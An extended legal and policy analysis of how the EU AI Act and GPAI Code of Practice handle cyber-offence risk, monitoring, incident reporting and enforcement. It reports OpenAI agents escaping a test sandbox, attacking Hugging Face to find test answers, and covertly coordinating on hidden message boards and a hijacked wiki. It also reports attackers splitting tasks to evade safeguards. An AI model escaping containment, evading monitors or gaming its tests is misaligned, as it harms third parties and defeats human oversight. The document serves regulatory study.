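The argument for the clauses is strongest when the rival model is open. Suppose anyone can download a model that is just as good at attacking hospitals, and criminals already use it. A second provider that keeps refusing security questions stops few attacks, inconveniences the hospital's own staff, and may lose customers to a less careful company. Relaxing those refusals could help defenders and leave the risk almost unchanged.

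However, each provider can use the others as an excuse. Suppose three companies have equally capable models, and total added losses are €22 million a year if all keep their safeguards and €212 million if at least one drops them. Once the first company drops its safeguards, the second and third can each claim that following it adds almost nothing. If the first then restores its safeguards, losses stay at €212 million because the other two have also dropped theirs. No company can now reverse the harm alone, so no company's marginal calculation includes it.

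Showing that two models are comparable is also difficult. Models with equal benchmark scores can still differ in speed, reliability or, as with the small model under Appendix 2, price. Digital Magazin raises the related problem of who decides whether a rival's model is really less safe or just marketed differently. A provider under commercial pressure should not make that judgment alone.

The wording of Measure 4.1 also supports the critics, since it concerns the risks of the provider's own model. The AI Office has nevertheless left limited room for a provider to justify relaxing safeguards by pointing to a rival model. To make a convincing case, the provider would need to name a rival model that attackers in the scenario can use, test both models under the same conditions, and estimate the total losses if other providers also relaxed their safeguards. The provider would relax only the safeguards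 that the rival model had made pointless, and restore them if that model became unavailable.

The normal progress of open models should not count as "exceptional" either. If they regularly catch up within four to seven months, almost every closed model will soon have an open equivalent, and applying the clause each time would make most safeguards temporary. It would be better to repeat the risk assessment when the equivalent appears. If the model's help has become ordinary by then, the new estimate may justify lighter safeguards without the clause. The estimate will also show whether hospitals are still exposed.

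## Monitoring and incident reporting after the assessment

A risk estimate starts to go out of date as soon as customers have the model. They connect it to new tools, criminals learn to get round its filters, and rivals release models of similar ability. Measure 3.5 therefore requires post-market monitoring, which Samwald and colleagues define as lasting from the day a provider places a model on the market until the provider retires it. The signatory uses the results to check whether the risk is still acceptable and whether its Model Report needs an update. It must also use its best efforts to collect evidence for its forecast of the next risk tier.

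### Watching the model in use

Monitoring has to gather information about what the model can do, what it tends to do and what effects it has. A signatory that sells its own products built on the model, such as a coding agent, must monitor the model inside those products. Otherwise it chooses its own methods, taking into account eleven examples in the Code. These are the most useful for cyber offence:

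- logging and analysing requests and answers in ways that protect users' privacy;
- searching known malware, software repositories and public forums for signs of how people use the model;
- recording breaches of the usage rules and any incidents that follow from them;
- paying people who find weaknesses, through a "bug bounty";
- reading the model's hidden chain of thought, the written reasoning that outsiders cannot see.

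In the hospital scenario, logs might show that one account had probed the gateways of 40 hospitals in a week. A provider that publishes its model's weights has no such logs for people who run the model on their own machines, so it depends on malware samples, forums and reports from victims.

At the Signatory Taskforce meeting on 17 July 2026, the AI Office explained that analysing how people use a model can form part of monitoring under Measure 3.5, and that the findings feed into several steps of the risk assessment. Usage data can improve estimates of quantities that no test before release can measure. In the hospital example, the provider guessed that its model would attract another 100 criminal groups. If it finds evidence in its logs of 30 or 300 instead, it should correct the estimate.

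Measure 3.5 also requires the signatory to give "an adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to the most capable model version on the market, to the matching version with the fewest safeguards, and to the chains of thought of both where they exist. The Code does not specify how many evaluators are adequate. The duty does not apply to a risk for which the model is "similarly safe or safer".

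A signatory may not delay publication of these evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for instance because publication would materially increase the risk. It also may not retaliate against them, legally or technically, as long as they follow certain rules, such as not deliberately disrupting the service. This protection is valuable in cybersecurity because a researcher testing a filter has to send the model the same requests a criminal would.

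### Updating the Model Report

Under Measure 7.6, a signatory must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification for accepting the risk. Examples include a change in the model's capabilities or uses, a better testing method, and a serious incident involving the model or a similar one. An incident involving one company's model can therefore oblige another company to reassess its own.

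The update requires a new full risk assessment. If the signatory makes a change to the model that requires an update, it must finish both the assessment and the update before customers get the changed version. In other cases it has "a reasonable amount of time", for which the Code does not specify a number of days. Once the signatory has approved the update, it has five business days to give the AI Office access to it.

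For its most capable models on the market, a signatory must also send an updated report at least every six months. If OpenAI gave the AI Office its report on Astra when it began to release the model on 3 September 2026, the next one is due by 3 March 2027. Samwald and colleagues allow three exceptions:

- the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report;
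- the signatory will place a more capable model on the market in less than a month;
- the model is "similarly safe or safer" for every systemic risk the signatory has identified.

The first exception could leave a gap, because an unchanged model can become more dangerous as attackers learn to use it better. The general duty to update still applies, but the signatory has to notice the change. A company that relies on the second exception should be ready to write the report anyway, since a launch can be delayed, as GPT-6.1 Astra's was.

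### Serious incidents and near misses

Commitment 9 covers harm that has already happened. It uses the AI Act's term "serious incident", which Article 3(49) defines as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of Union law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

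Measure 9.3 sets the deadline for the initial report by the type of harm:

| Harm | Deadline after the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyber-attacks and theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

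A signatory must also report if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm. Samwald and colleagues allow for exceptional circumstances. Recital (j) says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

Suppose the ransomware group uses a model to help encrypt the hospitals' records. If the hospitals can never recover some of their systems, the two-day deadline applies. If they restore everything within three weeks, a lawyer could argue that the disruption was reversible, but the attack would still be a serious cybersecurity breach with a five-day deadline. A signatory that cannot yet tell which deadline applies should report within two days.

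The initial report covers the dates, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its involvement, the company's response and any recommendations to the authorities. Until the incident is resolved, the signatory must send an update at least every four weeks. The final report is due within 60 days of resolution and adds an analysis of the root cause. An incident counts as resolved once the signatory has taken measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks.

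The Act's definition of "serious incident" does not mention cybersecurity breaches, and the Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over its own. A company could therefore argue that a break-in exposing a few passwords is not a serious incident. The better reading is that a serious breach normally counts, because Measure 9.3 names cyber-attacks and recital (i) calls for interpreting the Code in line with its purpose. Whether small or harmless intrusions count is still open to dispute.

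A near miss is a situation that could have become a serious incident but didn't. For example, an agent might escape from a test, reach a hospital's server and fail to log in. The Code sets no deadline for reporting a near miss on its own. The company may have to update its Model Report after a near miss, and its final report on a serious incident must include any pattern of near misses that it can reasonably connect to the incident. The AI Office may therefore learn of a near miss only after a related serious incident has happened.

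### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and had switched off some of the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity, according to Mondaq's *When An AI Agent Escapes The Sandbox*. The models ran in a sandbox, a test environment whose only connection to the internet was a utility for installing software packages. They found an unknown flaw in that utility, moved through OpenAI's research systems and reached a machine with internet access. DW quotes OpenAI as saying that the models used a substantial amount of computing power to find a way out.

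The models inferred that Hugging Face probably had the solutions to their test. They used a malicious dataset to make one of the company's servers run their code, then took control of it, collected passwords and access keys, and spread through several internal systems. Hugging Face found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials. It reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the intruder, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July.

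| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 July | The agents begin their escape during OpenAI's evaluation |
| 11–13 July | They attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion by an unidentified AI agent system |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces this publicly |
| 25 July | A five-day deadline counted from 20 July runs out |
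| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their investigations |

METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored, rather than steal the answers. According to OpenAI's technical report, a research model that the company used only internally had the broadest confirmed role. The Digital SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe.

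OpenAI's monitoring did not catch the agents sharing exploits before the attack. Küsters's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* summarises a talk that two OpenAI employees gave at a security conference on 5 August. The agents had turned an internal package manager into a message board, where they shared working exploits. OpenAI discovered the board only after about two months, when heavy traffic from the models caused an outage. It reset the board and closed the flaws that had made it possible, but a model that was still running rebuilt it within two days. The renewed sharing eventually led to the attack.

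According to that account, OpenAI had found agents sharing exploits before they reached Hugging Face. That discovery could not start the reporting deadline for the attack, which had not yet happened, but it was arguably a near miss and a reason to repeat the risk assessment.

The five-day deadline depends on when OpenAI became aware of its models' part in the attack. Counting from 20 July, the deadline was 25 July. That was a Saturday, but the deadline presumably didn't move to Monday, because it isn't set in "business days" as some others in the Code are. If OpenAI already had good reason to suspect its agents when Hugging Face made its announcement on 16 July, the deadline was 21 July. Because the count begins with awareness, a company with poor monitoring has longer to report after an attack than one that detects it at once.

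### What OpenAI reported to the AI Office

OpenAI did report the attack to the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported that Commission officials said on 31 July that both companies had told them about recent incidents before making the incidents public. If OpenAI told the Commission before its 21 July announcement, it did so well within five days of 20 July. But that briefing may not have been an initial report with all seven items, and it is unclear when OpenAI submitted the formal report.

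The officials left open whether they would follow up formally. The AI Office later judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and asked for more information, including about monitoring, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as relayed by Hardwareluxx. By mid-October the Commission had not announced any infringement or fine.

OpenAI's handling of two other incidents is less clear. In spring 2026, its agents occupied a disused German-language wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts, using it to pass messages to one another. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report but would not say when it did so. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported this incident. The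 two accounts contradict each other, though The Next Web's is more specific because it names the official who confirmed the filing.

In the other case, independent researchers said OpenAI agents had targeted the software registry RubyGems in May and tried to exploit a newly discovered flaw. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the claim about the flaw. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the incident but had received no formal report. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may interpret "serious incident" narrowly.

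The wiki case shows how the reporting rules could be interpreted narrowly. The agents stole nothing and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm, so none of the four deadlines clearly applies, as The Next Web notes. But the behaviour was an important warning, because agents that OpenAI wanted to keep apart found a way to coordinate outside its control. A signatory that reports only proven damage would leave the AI Office without the evidence most useful for preventing the next attack.

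### Models used only inside a company

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, Lawfare, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face attack was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. Whether an attack is reportable can depend partly on which models were involved. GPT-5.6 Sol was on the European market, so OpenAI already had reporting duties for it. If the unreleased research model had acted alone, OpenAI could have argued that it had no such duties.

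Küsters makes the strongest objection to covering unreleased models, arguing that the attack probably falls outside the reporting rules because OpenAI was testing an unreleased model internally. Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development before a provider places a model on the market or puts it into service, and the reporting duty in Article 55(1)(c) applies to models on the market.

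*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), also on Lawfare, argues that companies cannot assume the Act does not cover models they keep in-house. The legal argument for coverage starts from the Commission's position, described earlier, that a provider normally places a systemic-risk model on the market when it puts the model into service in its own system. A company whose engineers use an unreleased model every day to write software is therefore doing more than testing it, even if no customer ever sees it.

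This argument is persuasive for a model in regular internal use but much weaker for one that a company has only tested. Hardwareluxx also reports a Commission official's suggestion that the Act may apply on another basis, if a model breaks out of its test environment and affects the EU market. That would make sense as policy, but Article 2(8) depends on the kind of activity and when it takes place, and does not mention its effects. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose. That hardly describes an accidental escape, even one in which the model attacks a company's live servers.

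An apparently internal model could fall within the rules in two ways. First, versions with different safeguards are the same model under the Code, so GPT-5.6 Sol was still a model on the market when OpenAI tested it with filters off. Second, if OpenAI's research model came from the same large pre-training run as a product already on sale, it would count as a version of that product under the Commission's guidelines, and the objection based on Article 2(8) would largely fail.

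Signatories to the Code commit to tracking and reporting serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which under recital (a) includes development before release. A signatory that did not report an attack by an unreleased model would therefore break its commitment. But the AI Office gets its power to fine from the Act, so it would probably struggle to punish that failure if a court found that the Act did not apply.

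Küsters recommends that the Commission clarify how companies should report incidents that occur during pre-release tests, either in the Code or in guidance on Article 55. He points to aviation, where independent accident investigators also examine test flights. The comparison is apt because developers usually learn during tests what a new model can do, and that is also when it is least clear how the law applies.

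### Attacks without a malicious user

The formula behind the hospital estimate starts with the number of malicious attackers. For the attack on Hugging Face that number is zero, so the formula gives an expected loss of zero. A signatory needs a separate calculation for attacks that begin with the model:

expected yearly loss = runs × chance of an unauthorised attack per run × damage per attack

Anthropic's experience gives a rough idea of the second quantity. After the Hugging Face attack, it reviewed more than 140,000 of its own evaluation runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had accessed other organisations' systems, or about one in 47,000 runs. At that rate, a company with a million similar runs a year would expect about 21 such incidents, so a tiny risk per run can become a large one across a testing programme. The figure may not carry over to other companies, because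 Anthropic's incidents resulted from a configuration error that connected the tests to the internet.

Anthropic's models got into systems through weak passwords and unprotected access points, without using any new software flaw. A model well below the highest capability tiers could carry out the same kind of attack on a hospital that has these weaknesses.

A signatory that assesses only the risk from malicious users will also credit the wrong safeguards. Vetting customers cannot stop a model that has no customers, and filters cannot help in a capability test that requires the company to turn them off. The sandbox is then the main safeguard, and the signatory should test it as thoroughly as a filter. The Code's glossary already counts hostile operations by AI models among the "insider threats" covered by its security rules.

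Testing one agent at a time would also have missed an important part of the danger, which was that once one agent found a way past the sandbox, others could use it. A signatory that runs hundreds of agents at once should test them together and check whether they communicate through channels it did not provide.

### What monitoring can establish

Observed misuse can disprove a claim that a model is safe. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. The attackers got round the model's safeguards partly by dividing the work into tasks that looked harmless. The campaign showed that such a model can help with a serious attack and that its safeguards do not always prevent one.

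The campaign does not show how much the model increased the group's success, because a well-funded state group might have broken into the same organisations without it. It also does not show how many other groups did the same thing undetected. A signatory can use the case to show that a route to harm exists, but needs other evidence to estimate how often attackers use it.

A provider learns much less from detecting no attacks than from detecting one. Suppose it thinks there is a 20% chance that criminals are using its model in serious attacks, and its monitoring would have a 30% chance of detecting them within a year. If a year passes without an alarm, the chance that criminals are using the model this way falls only to about 15%. If the monitoring would have a 90% chance of detecting them, it falls to about 2%. A provider that cites a year without alarms in its Model Report should therefore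 also report how likely its monitoring is to detect attacks. It can measure this by having skilled testers stage attacks through ordinary accounts and counting how many its monitors catch.

Reading the model's chain of thought improves detection only up to a point. According to Küsters, some of the OpenAI agents appear to have recognised in their written reasoning that their actions were illegitimate, but the company would have had to find this evidence among millions of records without overwhelming its staff with false alarms. He also cites research in which models that exploited flaws in their tests mostly disclosed this in fewer than 20% of cases. In the Hugging Face case, the first useful clue was unusual traffic, which suggests that a provider should also monitor its computers and networks.

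In all three cases, outsiders noticed what OpenAI had missed. Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its systems, and independent researchers uncovered the activity on the wiki and at RubyGems. Measure 9.1 requires signatories to make it easier for outsiders to report incidents by telling users and other third parties about any direct reporting channels. Employees and contractors can also write to the AI Office anonymously through its whistleblower tool, and companies that build on another provider's model can complain to the Commission under Article 89(2), as Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains. These channels are especially useful for incidents during internal tests, which customers cannot see.

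## What evidence the AI Office can demand and reasonably expect

The AI Office relies mainly on the Model Report, which a signatory must prepare under Commitment 7, to learn how a provider tested its model and why it decided to release it. Outsiders cannot see either, though they can report attacks they notice. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission can also demand evidence that a provider has left out.

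### What the Model Report must contain

Samwald and colleagues spread the contents over five measures. These are the main requirements for cyber offence:

- **Measure 7.1:** what the model can do and tends to do, how people are likely to use it, and how its versions differ. The signatory must also list the topics on which the model should refuse instructions, which shows where the company draws the line between defensive and offensive hacking.
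- **Measure 7.2:** a detailed justification for accepting the risk, including the safety margin, the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would lapse, and an account of how the company reached its decision.
- **Measure 7.3:** the risk model, the risk estimate, the safeguards, and all test results that help to explain the risk. For each test, the signatory describes the tasks, the scoring and the elicitation, and compares the model's scores with human ones where it can.
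- **Measure 7.4:** any available reports by outside evaluators and security reviewers. A signatory that used no outside evaluators must show that one of the two exceptions applied.
- **Measure 7.5:** developments that change the risk beyond this one model, such as a much cheaper training method or a chain of thought that people find harder to read.

Because Measure 7.3 uses the word "all", a company that runs six hacking tests cannot report only the two on which its model did badly. The company must also provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. For an attack on a simulated network, one sample could be the complete log of a run. The company must add any particular runs that shaped its view of the risk, and the AI Office can ask for a larger random sample.

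Five samples will usually reveal a common problem but not a rare one. If a model refused to cooperate in 20% of runs, the chance that at least one of five samples shows a refusal is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. If it cheated in 2% of runs, the chance of seeing an example is only about 10%, and the AI Office would need about 150 samples to raise that chance to 95%. It should therefore use its right to ask for more samples whenever a rare behaviour would matter.

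Outside evaluators keep control over the publication of their findings, and a signatory does not endorse a report by attaching it. But signatories must attach these reports only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow, so a company could write a restrictive contract and later cite it as the reason for leaving the report out. The AI Office should ask for any such contract when a report is missing.

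Under Measure 7.7, the AI Office must have access to the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, without redactions unless national security law requires them. A signatory acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version without delay. The interim version needs only the information in Measures 7.2 and 7.5. Customers could therefore use a model with strong hacking capabilities for three weeks before the AI Office sees the documented test results.

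The signatory must also keep more detailed records that the AI Office can request, including its key decisions and why it chose particular methods. Measure 10.1 requires it to keep the technical documentation for at least ten years after the model's release.

### What the public sees

The public summary under Measure 10.2 need only describe the assessment results and the safeguards at a high level. The signatory may remove anything that would weaken the safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

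In the hospital example, the AI Office would receive the number of successful runs, the logs and the estimated losses. A public summary might state only that the company tested the model on simulated networks and found the risk acceptable with safeguards. An independent researcher could not tell from the summary whether the company ran ten tests or 300. Apart from the evaluators, the AI Office may be the only outsider able to check most of the evidence.

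### The powers in force since August 2026

The Commission can ask a provider for the documentation it must keep under Articles 53 and 55, or any other information the Commission needs, according to an enforcement guide from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk. This power comes from Article 91 of the AI Act, so it isn't limited to the contents of a Model Report and also covers providers that haven't signed the Code. A request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline and the possible fines, according to Mondaq.

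Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate the model itself if the answers are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks. Before August, access to a model depended largely on the provider's goodwill. KFGO reported that a Commission spokesperson said in May 2026 that OpenAI had offered access on its own initiative, while talks with Anthropic had not reached that stage. The Decoder reported that the Commission had not yet decided which EU bodies would receive access.

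The European Commission no longer has to wait for providers to offer access to their models. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how evaluations work and entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can order access to the weights, the source code and the infrastructure that hosts the model, up to everything the provider's own employees can access. It can also require the provider to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity.

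The last power is especially useful for cyber tests. The AI Office could run a model without safeguards on a private simulated network, and the company would not learn the layout or the solution. The Office could then use the same network to test a competitor's model.

Article 93 allows the Commission to request that a provider comply with its duties, or that it restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can also request that the provider add safeguards.

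Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do so if the provider breaches the relevant provisions of the Act, ignores an information request or gives a misleading answer, refuses access for an evaluation, or fails to carry out a corrective measure.

Before the Commission imposes a fine, it must give the provider at least 21 days to respond in writing to its preliminary findings. In urgent cases, the implementing regulation lets it order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. For this it needs an initial finding that the provider has broken the Act and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. The Commission can therefore sometimes stop a release, even though the Code does not make releases depend on the AI Office's approval.

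### The first requests

The Commission sent its first requests in late August 2026. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) gives 24 August. The earlier date is more likely for at least some of them, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies had already received requests.

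Mondaq describes two sets of requests from the AI Office. One covered model security, independent external evaluation and monitoring after release. The other, on transparency and copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. In his experience, the AI Office had been very cooperative until then, and it now expected providers to have their documentation ready.

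The Commission did not publish the recipients' names. In October its executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). A request does not imply that a company has broken the law (Arab 48, *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*, 2026).

ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on 6 November about the cases in which their agents escaped from tests, and that by 9 November the AI Office was analysing their answers. Virkkunen told journalists that both companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some incidents from the press, and she thought the companies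 did not always know what their agents were doing.

In its new questions, the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Measure 7.5 directly covers that subject, so a signatory that has noticed the problem should already have described it in its Model Report.

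Virkkunen said investigations were a possible next step. By early December the Commission did not appear to have announced an Article 92 evaluation, formal proceedings or a fine against either company.

### What makes a demand reasonable

The Commission's powers determine what it may ask for, but not how much evidence should satisfy it. Samwald and colleagues give no single test for this, but three principles in the Code's recitals suggest one.

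The first is the state of the art. Recital (a) often requires providers to use at least the best available methods, so a provider cannot excuse a weak test by showing that its competitors use it too. By the same reasoning, the AI Office cannot fault a provider for lacking evidence that no existing method can produce.

The second is proportionality. Under recital (c), the level of detail in documentation and reporting should match the risk. One way to apply this is to ask whether a further test could change the decision, and how much harm that would prevent. A test is worth its cost if

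chance of finding a serious problem × harm avoided > cost of the test

In the hospital example, the model adds €22 million to the expected yearly loss if its safeguards work and €154 million if experienced criminals can get round them. Suppose skilled testers could attack the safeguards for longer at a cost of €1 million, and the company could repair whatever they found. Finding such a weakness would avoid an expected loss of €132 million a year, so the test is worthwhile even if the chance of finding one is only 1%. For a weak model whose safeguards prevent €2 million of harm, the chance would have to be at least 50%.

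Nobody has to do this exact calculation, and it omits deaths and the cost to defenders of a delayed release, but it shows why the same demand can be reasonable for Astra and excessive for a much weaker model. Recital (f) adds some flexibility, because a provider deserves credit if it can demonstrate equal or better safety by more efficient means.

The third principle is precaution. Recital (g) stresses its importance where scientific data do not yet allow a complete assessment. The only consequence the recital mentions is that providers should take current trends into account when they identify risks. The Code's rules on safety margins and on failed searches for outside evaluators go further, because they count missing evidence against proceeding even when the provider is not to blame.

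Based on these principles, the AI Office can expect any evidence that the best existing methods can produce with effort proportionate to the risk. Where evidence is missing, it can expect the provider to act as if the unfavourable answer might be true, for instance by restricting access until it knows more.

### What providers can supply now

The table applies this standard to a frontier model with strong hacking skills.

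| Group | Evidence | What it takes | Reasonable response if it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can be expected now | Full test logs, on request | The provider already has the files | Treat the test result as unsupported |
| | Elicitation details: model version, tools, budget, number of attempts | A few pages of description | Assume that attackers would get more out of the model |
| | External tests | Early planning and at least four weeks of testing | Require proof of the search for evaluators and a wider safety margin |
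| | Stated conditions of lapse | A decision by the company | Send the report back |
| Can be expected at a cost | Human uplift studies | Hundreds of participants and several months | Assume high uplift, or restrict access |
| | Tests on defended networks | A security team that responds to the attack | Do not credit the target's defences with stopping the model |
| | Repeated runs on several networks | More computing time and more test environments | Use the upper end of the confidence interval |
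| Nobody can yet supply | A validated probability of a catastrophic attack | Centuries of data, or a proven theory of rare attacks | Accept a range with stated assumptions |

The first group of evidence takes little extra work to supply because a competent provider produces nearly all of it during its own assessment. Samwald and colleagues do not require the provider to attach every log, but Article 91 covers any information the Commission needs. A provider that has deleted its logs cannot show that its model failed because it lacked skill.

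The costs in the second group are modest for a company that trains frontier models. Paying 276 participants to work 40 hours each in an uplift study would cost €552,000 at an assumed €50 an hour. Running 300 attempts on a simulated network would cost €150,000 at an assumed €500 each. Time is a bigger obstacle, but a provider could begin the uplift study with a broad group of users and continue it after a restricted launch.

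Defended networks are harder to build because someone has to act as the hospital's security team in every run, or write software that does so convincingly. Recital (e) encourages providers to share evaluation methods and infrastructure. If providers shared a defended network, they could split the cost and compare scores, but they would need a way to stop anyone from training on it.

The third group requires distinguishing an estimated probability from a validated one. Measure 3.4 requires signatories to estimate the probability of harm, which all of them can do. For a rare catastrophe, however, nobody can validate the estimate against experience. Ruling out a yearly probability of 0.5% at 95% confidence would take about 600 years without such an attack, with models and defences staying the same throughout.

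Demanding that number would lead to either false precision or a permanent ban. The AI Office can still ask where the estimate came from, how far the experts disagreed, and which assumption affects the estimate most. It can also insist that the provider validate the parts that experiments can check, such as the success rate against one type of gateway.

### Two reports on the same model

A fictional company plans to sell a coding model in the EU through its own servers. Its main cyber scenario is the attack by ten professionals on the hospital network. It could send the AI Office either of these Model Reports.

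| | First report | Second report |
|---|---|---|
| Network tests | 60 complete attacks in 240 runs on four undefended networks, and 3 in 60 runs on a defended one | No complete attack in ten runs on one undefended network |
| Elicitation | Version without refusals, the tools customers use, up to €500 of computing time per run | "State-of-the-art elicitation" |
| Samples | Five random logs per test and the logs of all 63 successes | Five "representative" logs |
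| Safeguards | 20 skilled testers spent 80 hours each. Two obtained a complete attack, and 20 new testers failed after the repair | The filter blocks 97% of harmful requests |
| External evaluation | 25 business days with the version without refusals, full report attached | Six business days with the customer version, summarised in one sentence |
| Risk estimate | 21–30 successful hospital attacks a year with safeguards, about 20 without the model, and a separate range for a rare catastrophe | "Low" |
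| Safety margin | Assumes 60% longer tasks within a year and safeguards that lose a third of their effect | "Conservative" |
| Conditions of lapse | A new way round the safeguards that takes under 80 hours, or success above 10% on the defended network | "A significant change in capabilities" |

Every statement in the second report could be true. A model that completes a quarter of its attacks on undefended networks has about a 6% chance of failing ten times in a row. But suppose four of the ten runs ended only because the model had used up its computing time. If the company had picked five logs at random, it would have had a 2.4% chance of missing all four. Instead, it chose "representative" logs from the other six, which hid the weakness of its test.

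The AI Office should put these questions to the company:

1. How did you choose the five logs? Please send all ten.
2. Which version of the model did you test, with what tools and budget, and how many runs ended in a refusal or at a limit?
3. Why would ten professional criminals not get more out of the model than your testers did?
4. How many skilled people tried to defeat the filter, for how long, and how often does it miss an attack that someone has split into harmless-looking requests?
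5. Why did the outside evaluators have only six days, and why did they not test a version with fewer safeguards? Please send their full report.
6. What probability and severity does "low" stand for, and does it assume that the safeguards work?
7. How large is the safety margin, and what past errors did you base it on?
8. Which measurable event would make you withdraw your justification?

The Commission would be wise to ask these questions in a formal request under Article 91, because a misleading answer is itself a ground for a fine. To fine a provider for a misleading Model Report, the Commission would have to show that the provider breached one of its other duties. If the provider still cannot explain why its model failed, the Commission has a good reason to test the model under Article 92.

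The first report provides sufficient evidence, but it also contains much worse news than the second, and the AI Office may still conclude that up to ten additional hospital attacks a year are too many. If the AI Office reacts only to bad results, companies will learn to test less and report vaguely. The Office should therefore treat an unexplained gap in a report at least as severely as a bad result.

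Virkkunen told the German news agency dpa that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market, Rhein-Zeitung reported. This is sensible if the danger remains after safeguards are in place. But if the rule applied to a model's capability alone, it would penalise companies that describe their models honestly. It would also be stricter than the Code, which allows the release of a dangerous model if its safeguards make the risk acceptable.

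### How strict to be

Civil-society groups want the Commission to use its powers early. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that SaferAI and other organisations sent it a letter shortly before the powers took effect, urging it to act "with confidence and resolve". SaferAI's policy lead, Chloé Touzet, expected the first three to six months to shape enforcement for years. She wanted the AI Office to focus on the few providers with the most capable models, and suggested cyber risks as one place to start.

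Uuk summarises a November open letter to the European Council in which another group, including The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, went further and called for the full sequence of measures, from evaluations to removal from the market and fines. The group also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, including evaluation results.

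MLex's *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* reports that leading developers, including Google DeepMind and Anthropic, prefer standards written by the industry. This has a practical basis, since their staff know the models best and a common test method would make Model Reports easier to compare. But if these companies also decided what counts as a pass, they would have the same conflict of interest as providers that set their own risk tiers. The industry could propose the test methods, and the AI Office could decide how much evidence is enough.

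The Commission's position lies between these two. An official told Soares that the AI Office intends to maintain a "constructive dialogue" with providers. In guidelines quoted by the Future of Life Institute, the Commission promises signatories increased trust and says it will focus enforcement on whether they adhere to the Code. That focus should mean closer attention to the Model Report, because signatories use it to show that they have kept their commitments.

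The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offers a method for settling such questions. It is a legal study of Commitment 8, which covers who inside a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. The study interprets the text by its ordinary meaning, context and purpose, and applies the general principles of EU law known as proportionality and *effet utile* (reading a rule so that it has a practical effect). It also compares the Code with good practice in other safety-critical industries.

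The same method works for Commitment 7. *Effet utile* is a reason to reject a one-word justification, because the AI Office could not use it to check anything, while proportionality is a reason not to demand an uplift study for every minor update. The Future of Life Institute also interprets the Commission's fining power broadly, and thinks it probably extends to procedural duties such as cooperating with the Commission.

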